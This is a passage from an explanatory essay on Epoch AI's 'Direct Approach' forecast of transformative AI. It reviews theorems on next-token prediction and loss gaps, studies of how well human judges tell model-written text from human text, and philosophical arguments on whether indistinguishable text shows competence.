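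Cao and Vempala then show that the developer doesn't need to find the judge. Suppose a developer trains the best possible network of one size, then the best possible network of a slightly larger size, and the loss falls by less than ε²/(4*k*). If some judge had an advantage above ε over the first network, building that judge into the network would have lowered the loss by more than ε²/(4*k*), and the combined network would have fit within the larger size. The best network of that size did not lower the loss by that much, so no such judge exists.

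The loss can't fall below zero, so it can drop by that much only a limited number of times. A developer who picks the starting size at random from a wide enough range therefore has at least a 90% chance of needing only two sizes.

This means errors don't have to accumulate. A network trained only to predict the next token can, in principle, write *k* tokens in a row that no judge of bounded size and running time can tell from human text. The network size this requires grows only polynomially in *k* and doesn't depend on the document's length.

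We can conclude little from the theorem about any model that people have trained. It covers recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order and carries a memory forward, whereas GPT-2 and all 19 models in the 2025 drift experiments are transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each size, measured on the true distribution of text, and doesn't account for how much data that would take. Finally, the judge's advantage is an average over all the places in human documents where a continuation could begin, so a model could do well on that average and still be easy to tell from a human when it writes a paper from the first word.

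The procedure also needs a network of more than 10¹⁶ nodes to ensure that no judge is right more than 90% of the time over 5,600 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000. Before each prediction, the network in the proof works through every possible continuation of *k* tokens, about 10^26,000 of them. The bound on its running time is exponential in *k*.

Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text. One example is a document that gives a large random number followed by its prime factors. A judge can check the factors by multiplying them, but a model that has already written the number must factor it, which may be infeasible. An author who chose the primes first could have written the same document easily. Much expert writing is similar, since an abstract states a result that took months to find. This suggests that a model needs room to work out results before it writes them,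 whatever its loss.

The guarantee also assumes that a slightly larger network can incorporate any judge. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how close training can get to the best available model when even that model falls short of human text, as with the floor above the true entropy discussed earlier. For any objective in the style of next-token prediction, the guaranteed error relative to that best model must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. Other methods could avoid this growth in principle, given unlimited computing time.

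### Defects that the loss barely registers

The boosting lemma shows that training could reduce any fault a judge can detect, but doing so may lower the loss very little. If a judge correctly classifies 5,600-token papers nine times in ten, *a* is 0.8 and the lemma guarantees an improvement of only 0.8²/(4 × 5,600), or about 0.00003 nats per token. Chinchilla's loss gap is more than 8,000 times larger.

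That figure is a guaranteed minimum, and the real improvement would be larger. As shown earlier, a verdict that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of text requires at least 1.76 nats of evidence. Over 5,600 tokens, this is 0.0003 nats per token, which is ten times the lemma's figure but only a hundredth of the standard error in the refitted irreducible loss.

The numbers are so small because a fault that makes most of a model's papers worthless can add very little to its average loss on human papers. Suppose a model writes papers exactly as people do, except that 90% of them contain a fatal mistake no human author would make, such as a false step in the central proof. The model then gives each sound paper a tenth of the probability that a perfect model would. This adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to its total loss on each human paper, which is 0.0004 nats per token for a paper of 5,600 tokens.

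The drift in GPT-2 was easy to measure, but removing it might have reduced the loss only slightly. Braverman and colleagues' theorem guarantees a reduction of only about 0.004 nats per token from correcting a drift in perplexity from 23.7 to 61.2. This may help explain why the drift persists in larger models, since training can reduce the loss more by correcting the many small errors that occur on every line.

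A model that just meets the one-paper threshold at the median slowdown has a loss gap of 0.0167 nats, about forty times the amount the fatal mistake adds to the loss. The gap could come entirely from harmless preferences between synonyms, or partly from several faults that each ruin most papers. The average loss would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the model's long texts.

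## How much evidence do human judges miss?

If people can find a model's faults only by reading its text, the forecast depends on how much they notice. The slowdown factor expresses this as one number, which Epoch AI estimated by polling its own staff. Researchers have tested thousands of people on machine-written text, but mostly text from models that the formula doesn't describe.

### The proposed experiment

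Barnett and Besiroglu describe a way to measure the slowdown. A volunteer reads a text written either by people or by a model, pressing a key to reveal each word. Once 90% confident, the volunteer stops and labels the text "artificial" or "human-written". The volunteer earns rewards for speed and for calibration, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts should be right. Barnett and Besiroglu expect volunteers to improve with practice, and want to measure people who have had a lot of it.

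The loss gap gives the number of tokens an ideal judge would need, so

slowdown = tokens needed × gap / 1.76

If volunteers need 500 tokens on average to identify a model with a gap of 0.1 nats, the slowdown factor is about 28. Repeating the experiment with other models would test Barnett and Besiroglu's prediction that this factor stays constant.

If the number of tokens human judges need is inversely proportional to the gap, a forecaster can extrapolate from their results without using the ideal judge. Volunteers who need 500 tokens at a gap of 0.1 nats would need 5,600 tokens, the length of an average paper, if the gap shrank by a factor of 11.2 to 0.0089 nats.

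The reward for calibration is essential, because the 1.76 in the formula assumes that 90% of verdicts are right. Suppose that overconfident volunteers stop after 50 tokens and are right only 60% of the time. The formula would give a slowdown of 2.8, as if they were nearly ideal judges. For a judge who is right with probability *a* on both kinds of text, the 1.76 becomes

(2*a* − 1) × ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)]

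At 60% accuracy this is only 0.081 nats, and the slowdown is 62.

Nobody appears to have published results from this experiment, so the available estimates are informal, such as Barnett's range of 10 to 50. One reader of his forecast estimated 25 to 75, based on the judgment that ChatGPT clearly managed a tweet, very probably managed a short blog post and clearly failed at a research paper. However, that reader paired ChatGPT's writing with GPT-3's training compute. ChatGPT is a post-trained model and GPT-3 is a base model, and the two can differ greatly in how human their text looks.

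### What GPT-2's readers missed

The closest existing experiment predates the proposal and appears in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019). Raters read the first 16 tokens of a passage and judged whether a person or a machine wrote it. They judged again after the excerpt doubled in length, and so on up to 192 tokens. Half the passages were human web text, and the rest came from GPT-2 Large, a base model with 774 million parameters.

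Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, were right only about half the time, even when they read the full-length texts. University students who first went through ten examples together were right 71.4% of the time, and the best of them scored 85% or more.

The researchers generated the text in three ways. Untruncated sampling uses the model's raw probabilities, which the loss measures. Nucleus sampling drops the least likely tokens, here those that make up the last 4% of the probability, and top-k sampling keeps only the 40 most likely tokens. For each method, the researchers trained a classifier on 250,000 human and 250,000 generated passages. The last column of the table is the value of the expression above for the classifier's accuracy divided by its value for the students' accuracy.

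| Sampling method | Students' accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Classifier's evidence relative to students' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untruncated | 71% | 79% | 2.0 |
| Nucleus | 77% | 81% | 1.4 |
| Top-k | 64% | 88% | 9.4 |

The untruncated result gives a rough slowdown.

1. Verdicts that are right 71% of the time carry 0.376 nats. If evidence kept accumulating at the same rate, the students would need about 900 tokens to be right 90% of the time.
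2. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, and assuming that GPT-2 Large trained on about 10 billion tokens, its loss gap is about 1.04 nats.
3. The slowdown is then 900 × 1.04 / 1.76, or about 530.

An accuracy of 85% would imply a slowdown of about 160. Both slowdowns are well above the poll's median of 53.1, and the first is also above its 85th percentile of 290. They could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since the scaling law comes from different training data and a different tokenizer, and the human test used only 50 passages per sampling method.

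The classifier was also far from ideal. An ideal judge would need about two tokens to identify a model with a gap of 1.04 nats, but the classifier was still wrong a fifth of the time after 192 tokens. Its own slowdown is about 260, so a detector's accuracy can't substitute for the ideal judge's. A better substitute would compare the probabilities that GPT-2 and a much stronger language model give to each token, using the stronger model to represent human writers. It would still miss some evidence and so make the estimated slowdown too low, which is the safer direction of error for an upper bound on compute.

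The table is also evidence against a constant slowdown, because changing only the sampling method changed the students' shortfall relative to the classifier by a factor of about seven. Top-k text was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Ippolito and colleagues explain that people notice errors of meaning, which often follow from an unlikely word, while classifiers detect that common words occur too often.

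Better base models may widen the shortfall. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments with GPT-3's text. In one, people judged news articles correctly 52% of the time, and in another they were right only about 55% of the time even after training. For 200-token passages and a gap of about 0.3 nats, roughly what the scaling law gives for GPT-3, 55% accuracy implies a slowdown of about 3,000, and 52% implies about six times that. Accuracies this close to chance therefore can't give a precise estimate of the slowdown.

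If the slowdown rises as models improve, a formula that uses a constant value measured on a weak model would underestimate how much text a better model could write and still pass as human.

### Missed cues and misread cues

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere objected that a judge whose only fault was updating too slowly would be underconfident and could learn to correct for it. He suspected that people also misread evidence, and experiments on real judges support this.

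Novices are often overconfident. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), four people who rarely or never used language models for writing did barely better than chance at identifying machine-written articles, but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

Turing tests provide stronger evidence of misreading. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with 36% without that persona.

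The judges facing the persona were right only 27% of the time. Slow updating and inattention can't explain this, because a judge who correctly weighs even a little evidence does at least as well as a coin toss. These judges must have mistaken some signs of the model for signs of a person. The persona changed their verdicts by 37 percentage points without further training of the model.

The judge in the Direct Approach can't ask questions, which seems to make the task harder. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people read transcripts of earlier Turing tests. They were less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations, and did worse than chance overall.

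*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish Turing test in which judges gave repeated verdicts as the conversation went on. Of 178 verdicts from 36 games, 37% were right, 39% were wrong and 24% were "undecided". At the end of the games, 47% were right, 44% were wrong and only 8% were undecided. Excluding undecided verdicts, 49% were right over the whole game and 52% at the end. The judges became much more willing to decide as they read more text, but not clearly more accurate, though 36 games are too few to rule out a real improvement.

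Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured missed and misread cues separately. They collected short answers from people and from GPT-4 or GPT-5 to questions about characters' states of mind. More than 3,800 judges each saw one human and one machine answer to the same question and had to pick out either the human one or the machine one.

A simple statistical model using twelve features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, distinguished human answers from GPT-4's 98.3% of the time and from GPT-5's 92.5% of the time, so there was plenty of evidence in both cases. The researchers measured the judges' performance with d′, which is zero for pure guessing.

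| Judge's task | People judging GPT-4's answers (d′) | People judging GPT-5's answers (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the machine's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Find the person's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |

In standard models of such judgments, the evidence a judge uses is proportional to the square of d′. By that measure, people extracted about a third as much evidence from GPT-5's answers as from GPT-4's in the first task, and about 6% as much in the second. The statistical model extracted about half as much from GPT-5's answers as from GPT-4's. People's slowdown relative to the statistical model therefore grew by a factor of 1.5 to 8 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

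Zhao and colleagues then compared the features that judges relied on with the features that distinguished the answers. Overlap measures how well the two sets match, and alignment also takes into account whether judges read each feature in the right direction. When people looked for the human answer among GPT-5's, their overlap was 0.57 and their alignment was 0.35. GPT-5 scored above 0.9 on both when it acted as the judge. People seem to have ignored some informative features and misread others, so the attending fraction and Sempere's error rate each describe part of the problem.

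GPT-4 as a judge is the clearest case of misreading. It relied heavily on length, which was the most informative feature because GPT-4's answers were longer than people's. It tended to choose the longer answer both when looking for the machine's, which was correct, and when looking for the person's, where it did much worse than chance. A single slowdown factor can't represent this judge, because it would need to be negative in one task and positive in the other.

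### How much practice helps

People can learn to read the evidence better. Dugan and colleagues tested this with a game whose design resembles the proposed experiment. Players saw a passage one sentence at a time, knowing that a human wrote the first, and stopped when they thought a machine had taken over. They earned five points for stopping at the first machine-written sentence, one point fewer for each sentence after that, and nothing for stopping too early.

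The players were students in a university course on AI. Over 21,646 rounds, they found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. They averaged 2.08 points per round, while random play would have earned 1.31. In some rounds, the passage switched to an unrelated human news article instead of machine text. The researchers expected this switch to be trivial to spot, but players averaged only 2.75 points on these rounds, so inattention probably caused much of the lost score.

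One group of students received a detailed guide to machine-written text and extra course credit that depended on their score, and their scores rose as they played more rounds. The other group received basic instructions and a fixed amount of credit, and did not improve. The design can't separate the guide's effect from the reward's. The passages also came mostly from GPT-2 XL with heavily truncated sampling, so the scores don't translate into a slowdown.

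Russell and colleagues found a much larger effect of experience. They hired five people who often used language models for writing and gave them the same 60 articles as the four novices. These experts identified 93% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones as machine-written, compared with 57% and about 52% for the novices. Across five such sets, totaling 300 articles, the experts' majority vote was wrong only once. Only one commercial detector did as well.

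Both groups judged the same articles, so their slowdowns can be compared without knowing the loss gap. By the expression above, the experts' verdicts carried about 500 times as much evidence as the novices'. That ratio could easily be ten times too high, since it rests on four people whose accuracy was barely distinguishable from guessing. Even so, a tenfold gain from practice would reduce the slowdown for GPT-2's student raters from 530 to 53, the polled median.

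A safe upper bound on compute needs a low slowdown, so it has to come from the best judges available. Most of the large studies, however, have tested ordinary readers. For example, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people and found that they couldn't reliably tell human articles from those of six language models. Participants made only about two judgments each, so they had little chance to learn.

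Using chatbots doesn't reliably train people to tell model text from human text. Jones and Bergen found no consistent relation between how often judges used chatbots and how accurate they were. In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers but not human ones.

The experts' skill also depended partly on which model wrote the articles, though two individual failures didn't show up in the majority vote. One expert had concentrated on words that ChatGPT overuses, and mistook 30% of the human articles for machine articles when the latter came from Anthropic's Claude. Another identified at least 87% of the machine articles in the first three sets, but only 17% when they came from o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, because this expert had relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author.

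### Why chatbots are the wrong test subjects

These results are hard to use mainly because almost all the recent ones concern post-trained models, while the scaling law describes base models. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study most often cited words such as "crucial" and "vibrant" as signs of AI writing, followed by formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. There is no particular reason to expect this style from a base model unless its training text favours it. Post-training is designed to move a model's output away from typical human text and towards answers that people rate highly.

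Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that two commercial detectors rated text from the base version of Llama-3-8B, on average, 97% and 99% likely to be human-written, compared with 30% and 17% for text from the instruction-tuned version.

Combining a base model's gap with human judgments of a chatbot gives the wrong slowdown. Suppose experts need 500 tokens to identify a chatbot whose base model had a gap of 0.1 nats, but post-training raised the chatbot's divergence from human text to 0.5 nats. The base model's gap gives a slowdown of 28, while the chatbot's own divergence gives 142. The lower figure makes the experts look much closer to ideal than they are, because it leaves out the evidence that post-training added.

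In principle, a researcher could avoid this by measuring the chatbot's own loss on human text. That requires the probability the model gives to each token of the text, and companies generally don't release those probabilities for their leading chatbots. They are available for open models, but the large human studies have mostly used commercial ones.

Further training on human text can make a chatbot's writing more like a person's. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), people correctly classified tweets 61.2% of the time when the machine-written ones came from an ordinary chatbot, but 53.9% when they came from one with extra training on tweets. Cues that had helped people identify the ordinary chatbot's tweets misled them when they judged the other model's. But tweets are too short to test the long-range coherence that the forecast depends on.

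On longer texts, such training can leave conspicuous faults, which vary with the sampling temperature. In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, Rosmine (2026) trained post-trained Qwen3 models further on web documents. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, 36% of one model's texts contained non-English characters, compared with 0.1% of the human texts. At 0.7 this fell to 1%, but 53% of the texts had three sentences in a row that began with the same word, compared with 17% of the human texts. The results have not been peer reviewed, and Rosmine offers a competing training method as a service.

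Any reader would notice a stray Chinese character in an English essay, but many would overlook repeated sentence openings. The sampling temperature affects how often each flaw appears, so anyone who runs the proposed experiment has to set the temperature in advance. Only a temperature of 1 produces text from the distribution that the loss measures.

Tests of whether people can tell raw base-model text from human text seem to have ended with GPT-2 and GPT-3, and they used short passages. Ippolito and colleagues used at most 192 tokens, about a thirtieth of an average scientific paper, and Dugan and colleagues used at most ten sentences. In passages this short, no judge could have found a contradiction between a paper's methods and its conclusions.

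## Does indistinguishable text show human-level competence?

The last step of the Direct Approach is to infer a model's ability from judges' failure to tell its text from human text. This step depends on an assumption that Barnett and Besiroglu call "indistinguishability implies competence". Without it, the method would predict only when models' text becomes hard to tell from human text, not what the models can do.

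The assumption that indistinguishable text shows human-level competence is strongest when the judge has unlimited text, time and skill. Such a judge could use any defect to identify the model, so a model that escapes identification has none. In this form the assumption is close to a logical truth, though it covers only defects detectable from the text.

No finite model meets that standard, so the forecast relies on a weaker claim about a limited length of text. Suppose that a share *a* of human works have some property, and a share *b* of the model's works have it. A human work then carries, on average, at least this much evidence about its source:

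*a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln[(1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)]

If the total evidence per work is small, *a* and *b* must be close together, whatever the property is.

In Barnett and Besiroglu's example, a chess program has a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster, and they expect it to play about as well as a grandmaster, or possibly better. If it were 400 points weaker than a grandmaster on the Elo scale, chess's standard rating system, it would win about 9% of its games against typical grandmasters, who win half of their games against each other (ignoring draws). A judge who looked only at the results would need three to five games to identify it. At 40 moves a game, that is at most 200 moves, so a program with a k-performance of 250 can't be that weak.

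A program only 100 points weaker would win 36% of its games. A judge who saw only the results would need about 43 games, or 1,700 moves, to detect the difference. A k-performance of 250 moves therefore rules out large differences in strength but not small ones, which is good enough for a forecast of roughly human-level chess. But unlike a chess game, which ends with a result that no judge can overlook, a scientific paper doesn't come with a verdict on whether its conclusions are true.

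### From Turing's game to a lifelong pen pal

The assumption goes back to Alan Turing. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed the game that the Turing tests described earlier are versions of. He liked its question-and-answer format because it lets the interrogator bring up almost any field of human activity. But the judge in the Direct Approach can only read the text the model produces, so a weakness in a subject that seldom comes up may never show.

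Barnett and Besiroglu also cite *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992), in which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad discusses the assumption. He imagines a pen pal you have written to all your life but never met. You would have no doubt, from the letters alone, that your pen pal had a mind. If a machine could write the same letters, Harnad argues, it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a mind just because it was a machine.

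Harnad's standard is much stricter than the forecast's. He requires that no judge could tell the machine from a person over a whole lifetime, and he dismisses counting the percentage of judges fooled as "numerology". Someone who wrote a 500-token letter every week for fifty years would produce 1.3 million tokens. At the median slowdown, and with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, a threshold of that length would require about 5 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, compared with 2 × 10³¹ for the length of one paper.

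### Block's machine

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could behave exactly like an intelligent being without being intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence, using the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

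In his other example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. No judge could tell Jones's moves from a grandmaster's, because a grandmaster chose every one of them.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. A forecaster doesn't have to settle this dispute, because Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, while the forecast is about how AI systems will affect science and the economy. For example, an effective drug would help patients even if the machine that designed it had only looked it up in a table.

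His examples do show that a forecaster has to be careful about which behaviour to count. Jones can't play well without the grandmasters. A version of Block's machine that wrote papers could report only discoveries its programmers had already made. To be transformative, research by AI has to solve problems nobody has solved yet.

A language model can't be a complete lookup table because there are too many possible conversations to store, around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ by Block's estimate. Block replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, not practical. But he also suggests a more practical hybrid that stores fewer conversations and uses tricks for everything else, which might do as well as most people do when they are bored or distracted. Measuring a model's loss on text it never saw in training helps rule out simple lookup, but it can't rule out every trick.

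### Why the result is an upper bound

A machine can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. Turing pointed out that a person pretending to be a machine would fail at once, because people are slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A machine might likewise think very differently from us and so lose the imitation game. He considered this a strong objection to the game as a general test of thinking, but noted that it doesn't matter if a machine does play the game well. Chatbots are now an everyday example, since post-training makes a model more useful but its writing easier to recognise.

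If any model that writes text indistinguishable from human text is competent, but a competent model need not write such text, then the forecast gives an upper bound on the compute needed for competence. Convergence Analysis gives two reasons why the real requirement could be lower. AI systems may find better research methods than people use, and they may transform society through something other than science.

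An upper bound can be valid and still be useless. French, in *Peeking behind the screen*, illustrates this with an imaginary "Rock Test", which certifies people as strong if they can lift a rock weighing 25 tonnes. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody ever passes. French thinks the Turing test has the same problem when judges apply it rigorously, because only something with a human body and a human life behind it could pass. (The five-minute tests that GPT-4.5 passed with ordinary judges were not of this kind.)

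In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett calls his method's result a soft upper bound and acknowledges that it may be far above the compute actually required, which "could render the Direct Approach fairly useless". He and Besiroglu suggest using games to check how loose the bound is. A researcher could use the method to calculate the compute for human-level tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then compare the answers with the compute that successful programs needed.

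### Predicting more than the author could

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives another reason to expect a loose bound. He argues that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it. Cao and Vempala's factoring problem, discussed earlier, is one example.

His other examples are closer to ordinary writing. Researchers write a paper's results section after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the text before them. People make mistakes without trying to, but a good predictor has to predict which mistake a particular person is likely to make. And a writer may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

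Commenters objected to Yudkowsky's claim that a model's training task is "harder than being an actual human". A task's difficulty depends on how well someone has to do it, and people don't perform their own tasks perfectly either. Predicting the signals from one's own retina, for example, also leaves room for improvement beyond human level. Defenders read the claim more modestly, as saying that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. That weaker claim seems right, and the Direct Approach depends only on it.

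A model with a loss gap of zero would predict the results of experiments as well as the preceding text allows, which no human scientist can do. A gap close to zero may therefore require much more than human-level research ability. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what training rewards, not what a model has learned by the time it reaches a particular gap. A model can match people at prediction and still write badly, as GPT-2 did.

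### What 93 nats can hide

The argument that a model's defects will reveal it is strongest for an ideal judge, who misses nothing. The forecast uses a human judge with a median slowdown of 53.1, who reaches 90% confidence only after reading text that contains about 93 nats of evidence (53.1 × 1.76). The same evidence would give an ideal judge odds of about 10⁴⁰ to 1.

A model that just meets the one-paper threshold therefore writes papers that would give an ideal judge overwhelming evidence that a person didn't write them, and the human judge overlooks about 98% of this evidence. To conclude that the model is competent, we also have to assume that the overlooked differences have nothing to do with ability. They could all be slightly unusual choices between synonyms, but 93 nats is enough that they could also include serious faults.

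For example, suppose a paper reports ten experiments, and a perfect predictor could foresee each outcome with 90% confidence from the paper's methods and earlier research. A model with no scientific judgment gives each outcome a probability of 50%. Its expected log loss is then 0.37 nats per experiment higher than the perfect predictor's, or 3.7 nats in total, which is only 4% of the 93 nats.

We could avoid the extra assumption by requiring that even an ideal judge needs 5,600 tokens to tell the model's text from human text. The gap then has to fall to 1.76/5,600, or 0.00031 nats per token. With the printed constants, this takes about 10¹⁹ parameters and 6 × 10²² training tokens, or 3.5 × 10⁴² FLOP, which is about 170 billion times the compute required with a human judge. With the refitted constants, it takes about 8 × 10³⁸ FLOP.

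Even this would not guarantee competence. Suppose 90% of human papers reach a correct conclusion and, in the worst case, the entire gap between a model's text and human text comes from the model being wrong more often. The formula for a property that some works have then gives the lowest possible share of the model's papers that are correct.

| Requirement over 5,600 tokens | Evidence per paper (nats) | Correct papers in the worst case | Compute (FLOP) |
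|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge with a slowdown of 53.1 | 93 | Almost none | 2.1 × 10³¹ |
| Ideal judge | 1.76 | 10% | 3.5 × 10⁴² |
| Guarantee that 80% are correct | 0.037 | 80% | 3.1 × 10⁵³ |

The worst case is very unlikely, because a real model's gap will include many differences that don't matter. But the table shows how much the forecast depends on a judgment about which differences remain. Barnett once called 10⁴⁰ FLOP "a reasonable hard upper bound", which corresponds to a slowdown of about 2.5 for a single paper. So even his most cautious figure implies that the judge misses more than half of the evidence.

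Convergence Analysis defends using a human judge on the grounds that AI becomes transformative when its work is good enough by human standards, not by those of an ideal Bayesian. This argument holds for tasks meant to satisfy a reader, such as writing advertising or fiction, but not for designing a drug or a bridge, which can fail even if every expert who read the design approved of it.

Block also warned that some human judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, while others may accept a machine with no intelligence. The first error only loosens the forecast's bound, but the second invalidates it. His example of the second is Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines that picked out keywords and turned them into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

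The evidence that judges miss may be mostly unimportant. The student raters discussed earlier were better at noticing errors of meaning than unusual word frequencies. Barnett and Besiroglu also allow their judge unlimited time and tools, which can make a large difference when the work is easy to check. In one of their examples, a model writes software and the judge can see whether the code compiles and runs.

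The slowdown varies with the kind of mistake, and an upper bound depends on the slowdown for defects in competence. If judges spot false conclusions almost at once, the human-judge requirement is a safe upper bound. But if they can expose a false conclusion only by repeating the experiment, careful reading won't help. The experiment that Barnett and Besiroglu propose couldn't distinguish these cases, because it would measure a single average slowdown across defects in competence and other differences.

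### Average text and exceptional papers

The forecast applies a scaling law for general internet text to scientific papers. Convergence Analysis reports that Epoch AI sees no reason why the relationship shouldn't hold for papers too. But several readers of Barnett's post pointed out that the loss and its rate of improvement can differ between types of text. One added that developers have probably already trained on every paper they can get. If so, more web text might keep lowering the average loss without making the model better at science.

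Barnett agreed that this was a weakness. He had no scaling law for scientific text, and said he was presenting a method that others could update with better data. The error could be large. If the gap on papers were five times the average, a model that met the one-paper threshold on general text would pass as human for only about 1,100 tokens of a paper. Meeting the threshold on papers would take about 36,000 times as much compute, assuming the same exponents. Barnett suggested adding two orders of magnitude of compute for scientific text, which would cover a gap only about twice the average.

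Important papers also differ from earlier ones. A commenter suspected that the formula measures only the ability to "coherently rehash stuff that is already known". Barnett replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, rather than to copy a distribution exactly. He noted that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, although people might have expected it not to go beyond its training data.

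A poem is a weak example because it can be original without being correct. Another commenter proposed a better test, giving a model only the information Newton had and seeing whether it arrives at the laws of motion.

A threshold of one paper is also too short to reveal differences in how often a model makes rare discoveries. Suppose that one human paper in a thousand contains a major discovery, and that a model makes such discoveries ten times less often. The difference provides only 0.0014 nats of evidence per paper, so even an ideal judge who looked for nothing else would need to read about 1,250 papers. The lack of a major discovery in a single paper is almost no evidence that a model wrote it, since nearly all human papers lack one too.

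Sempere describes a stricter version of the test, in which a judge would need several papers to tell the model from a talented scientist. This would help the judge detect differences that show up in most papers, but not an inability to produce the rare work that may account for much of scientific progress. A model that passed might still be transformative by doing routine research cheaply and in large quantities, even if it couldn't match the best human scientists.

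### What happens before the writing

In his post, Barnett treats research as the single task of writing good papers. He acknowledges that scientists also propose hypotheses, design experiments and collect data. But he argues that if judges find the papers to be high quality, and they are "not fraudulent or p-hacked" (p-hacking means reporting only the analyses that happened to give a positive result), whatever produced them presumably carried out all of those steps reliably.

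This is a reasonable inference about a human laboratory, but it assumes that the reported work was done. The text can't establish that, because a flawless report of a clinical trial could be as fictitious as the plausible news reports in the earlier example.

A commenter similarly argued that we spend a great deal on scientific equipment because we have to check ideas against the world, and reading more text can't replace that. Barnett agreed. He said his main aim was to predict when language models could reason as reliably as people over long sequences, and that science needs more than good thinking. He also said he had not defended the assumption that transformative AI would soon follow such models, and that he found it questionable himself. The bound therefore applies only to the compute for a capable reasoner, and any further delay before that reasoner changes the world needs a separate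 estimate.

A paper's length also doesn't reflect much of the thinking that went into it. One reader pointed out that the equations that describe nature are short, but discovering them seems to require keeping many things in mind at once. A threshold based on the length of the finished paper could therefore be too low. The post contains no reply to this point, though Barnett did say that forecasters should treat the length as uncertain.

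Another reader concluded nearly the opposite, that a model able to write a new paper as fast as it generates text would be "ridiculously overpowered", because people take six or seven orders of magnitude longer. Both readers may be right, since they are describing different models. A model that wrote sound papers without preparation would be far more capable than a human scientist, but one whose papers only looked sound could be far less capable. Letting a model work through a problem before writing would make the task easier and so lower the compute it needs.

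A model trained only on text can also be confidently wrong about the events the text describes. Suppose a medical test comes back positive for half of all patients. A doctor reads each result, records it, and recommends treatment if it is positive. A model trained on these notes learns to write "The test was positive" half the time and to continue as confidently as the doctor does. Its notes have exactly the same distribution as the doctor's, so its loss gap is zero. But it has no access to the test results, so it is wrong about half of the patients.

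The commenter who questioned stationarity and ergodicity had this kind of error in mind. A human author writes the sentence about the test to report something that happened, but the model generates the same sentence when nothing has happened, then generates further text as if that sentence were an observation. Barnett mentioned in another reply that models hallucinate, or output falsehoods as fact, but he set the problem aside.

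Harnad raised the same difficulty for Turing's test in 1992. A pen pal that is only a computer can't tell you the colour of a flower you enclosed with its birthday letter. He concluded that a full test has to include everything people can do in the physical world. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, he later placed the pen-pal test in the middle of a hierarchy, above tests of isolated abilities and below tests of robots.

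Developers can partly solve the problem by giving models access to the missing causes. The same commenter suggested changing the training process so that models can act and see the results, and expected mathematics and programming to advance faster than other fields because this is easy to do there. A model can run its own program or check its own proof. A judge can too, which also makes competence in those fields much easier to verify from the text.

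## How have the forecasts fared?

As of late 2026, transformative AI has not arrived by the definition Barnett gave for Epoch AI in May 2023. He said he would date its arrival to the first year in which world output or energy use exceeded its previous peak by 30%, or in which fewer than a billion people remained alive.

The fact that human-level AI has not yet arrived is very little evidence against the Direct Approach. The current version of Epoch AI's interactive model gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2029. If its chance of arrival by late 2026 is about 25%, non-arrival by then would improve the odds of even a rival forecast that ruled out such an early date by a factor of only 1.33. A much longer wait would not settle the matter either, as a comparison with Bio Anchors shows.

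| If transformative AI has not arrived by | Chance of this in the interactive model | Chance of this in Bio Anchors | Shift in the odds towards Bio Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 43% | 92% | 2.1 times |
| 2050 | 15% | 53% | 3.5 times |
| 2100 | 9% | 22% | 2.4 times |

If human-level AI arrived early, that would not refute the method, which gives an upper bound on the compute needed. Sempere points out in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* that the forecast is also conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold. If they broke down, the forecast would no longer apply, but it would not have been proved wrong.

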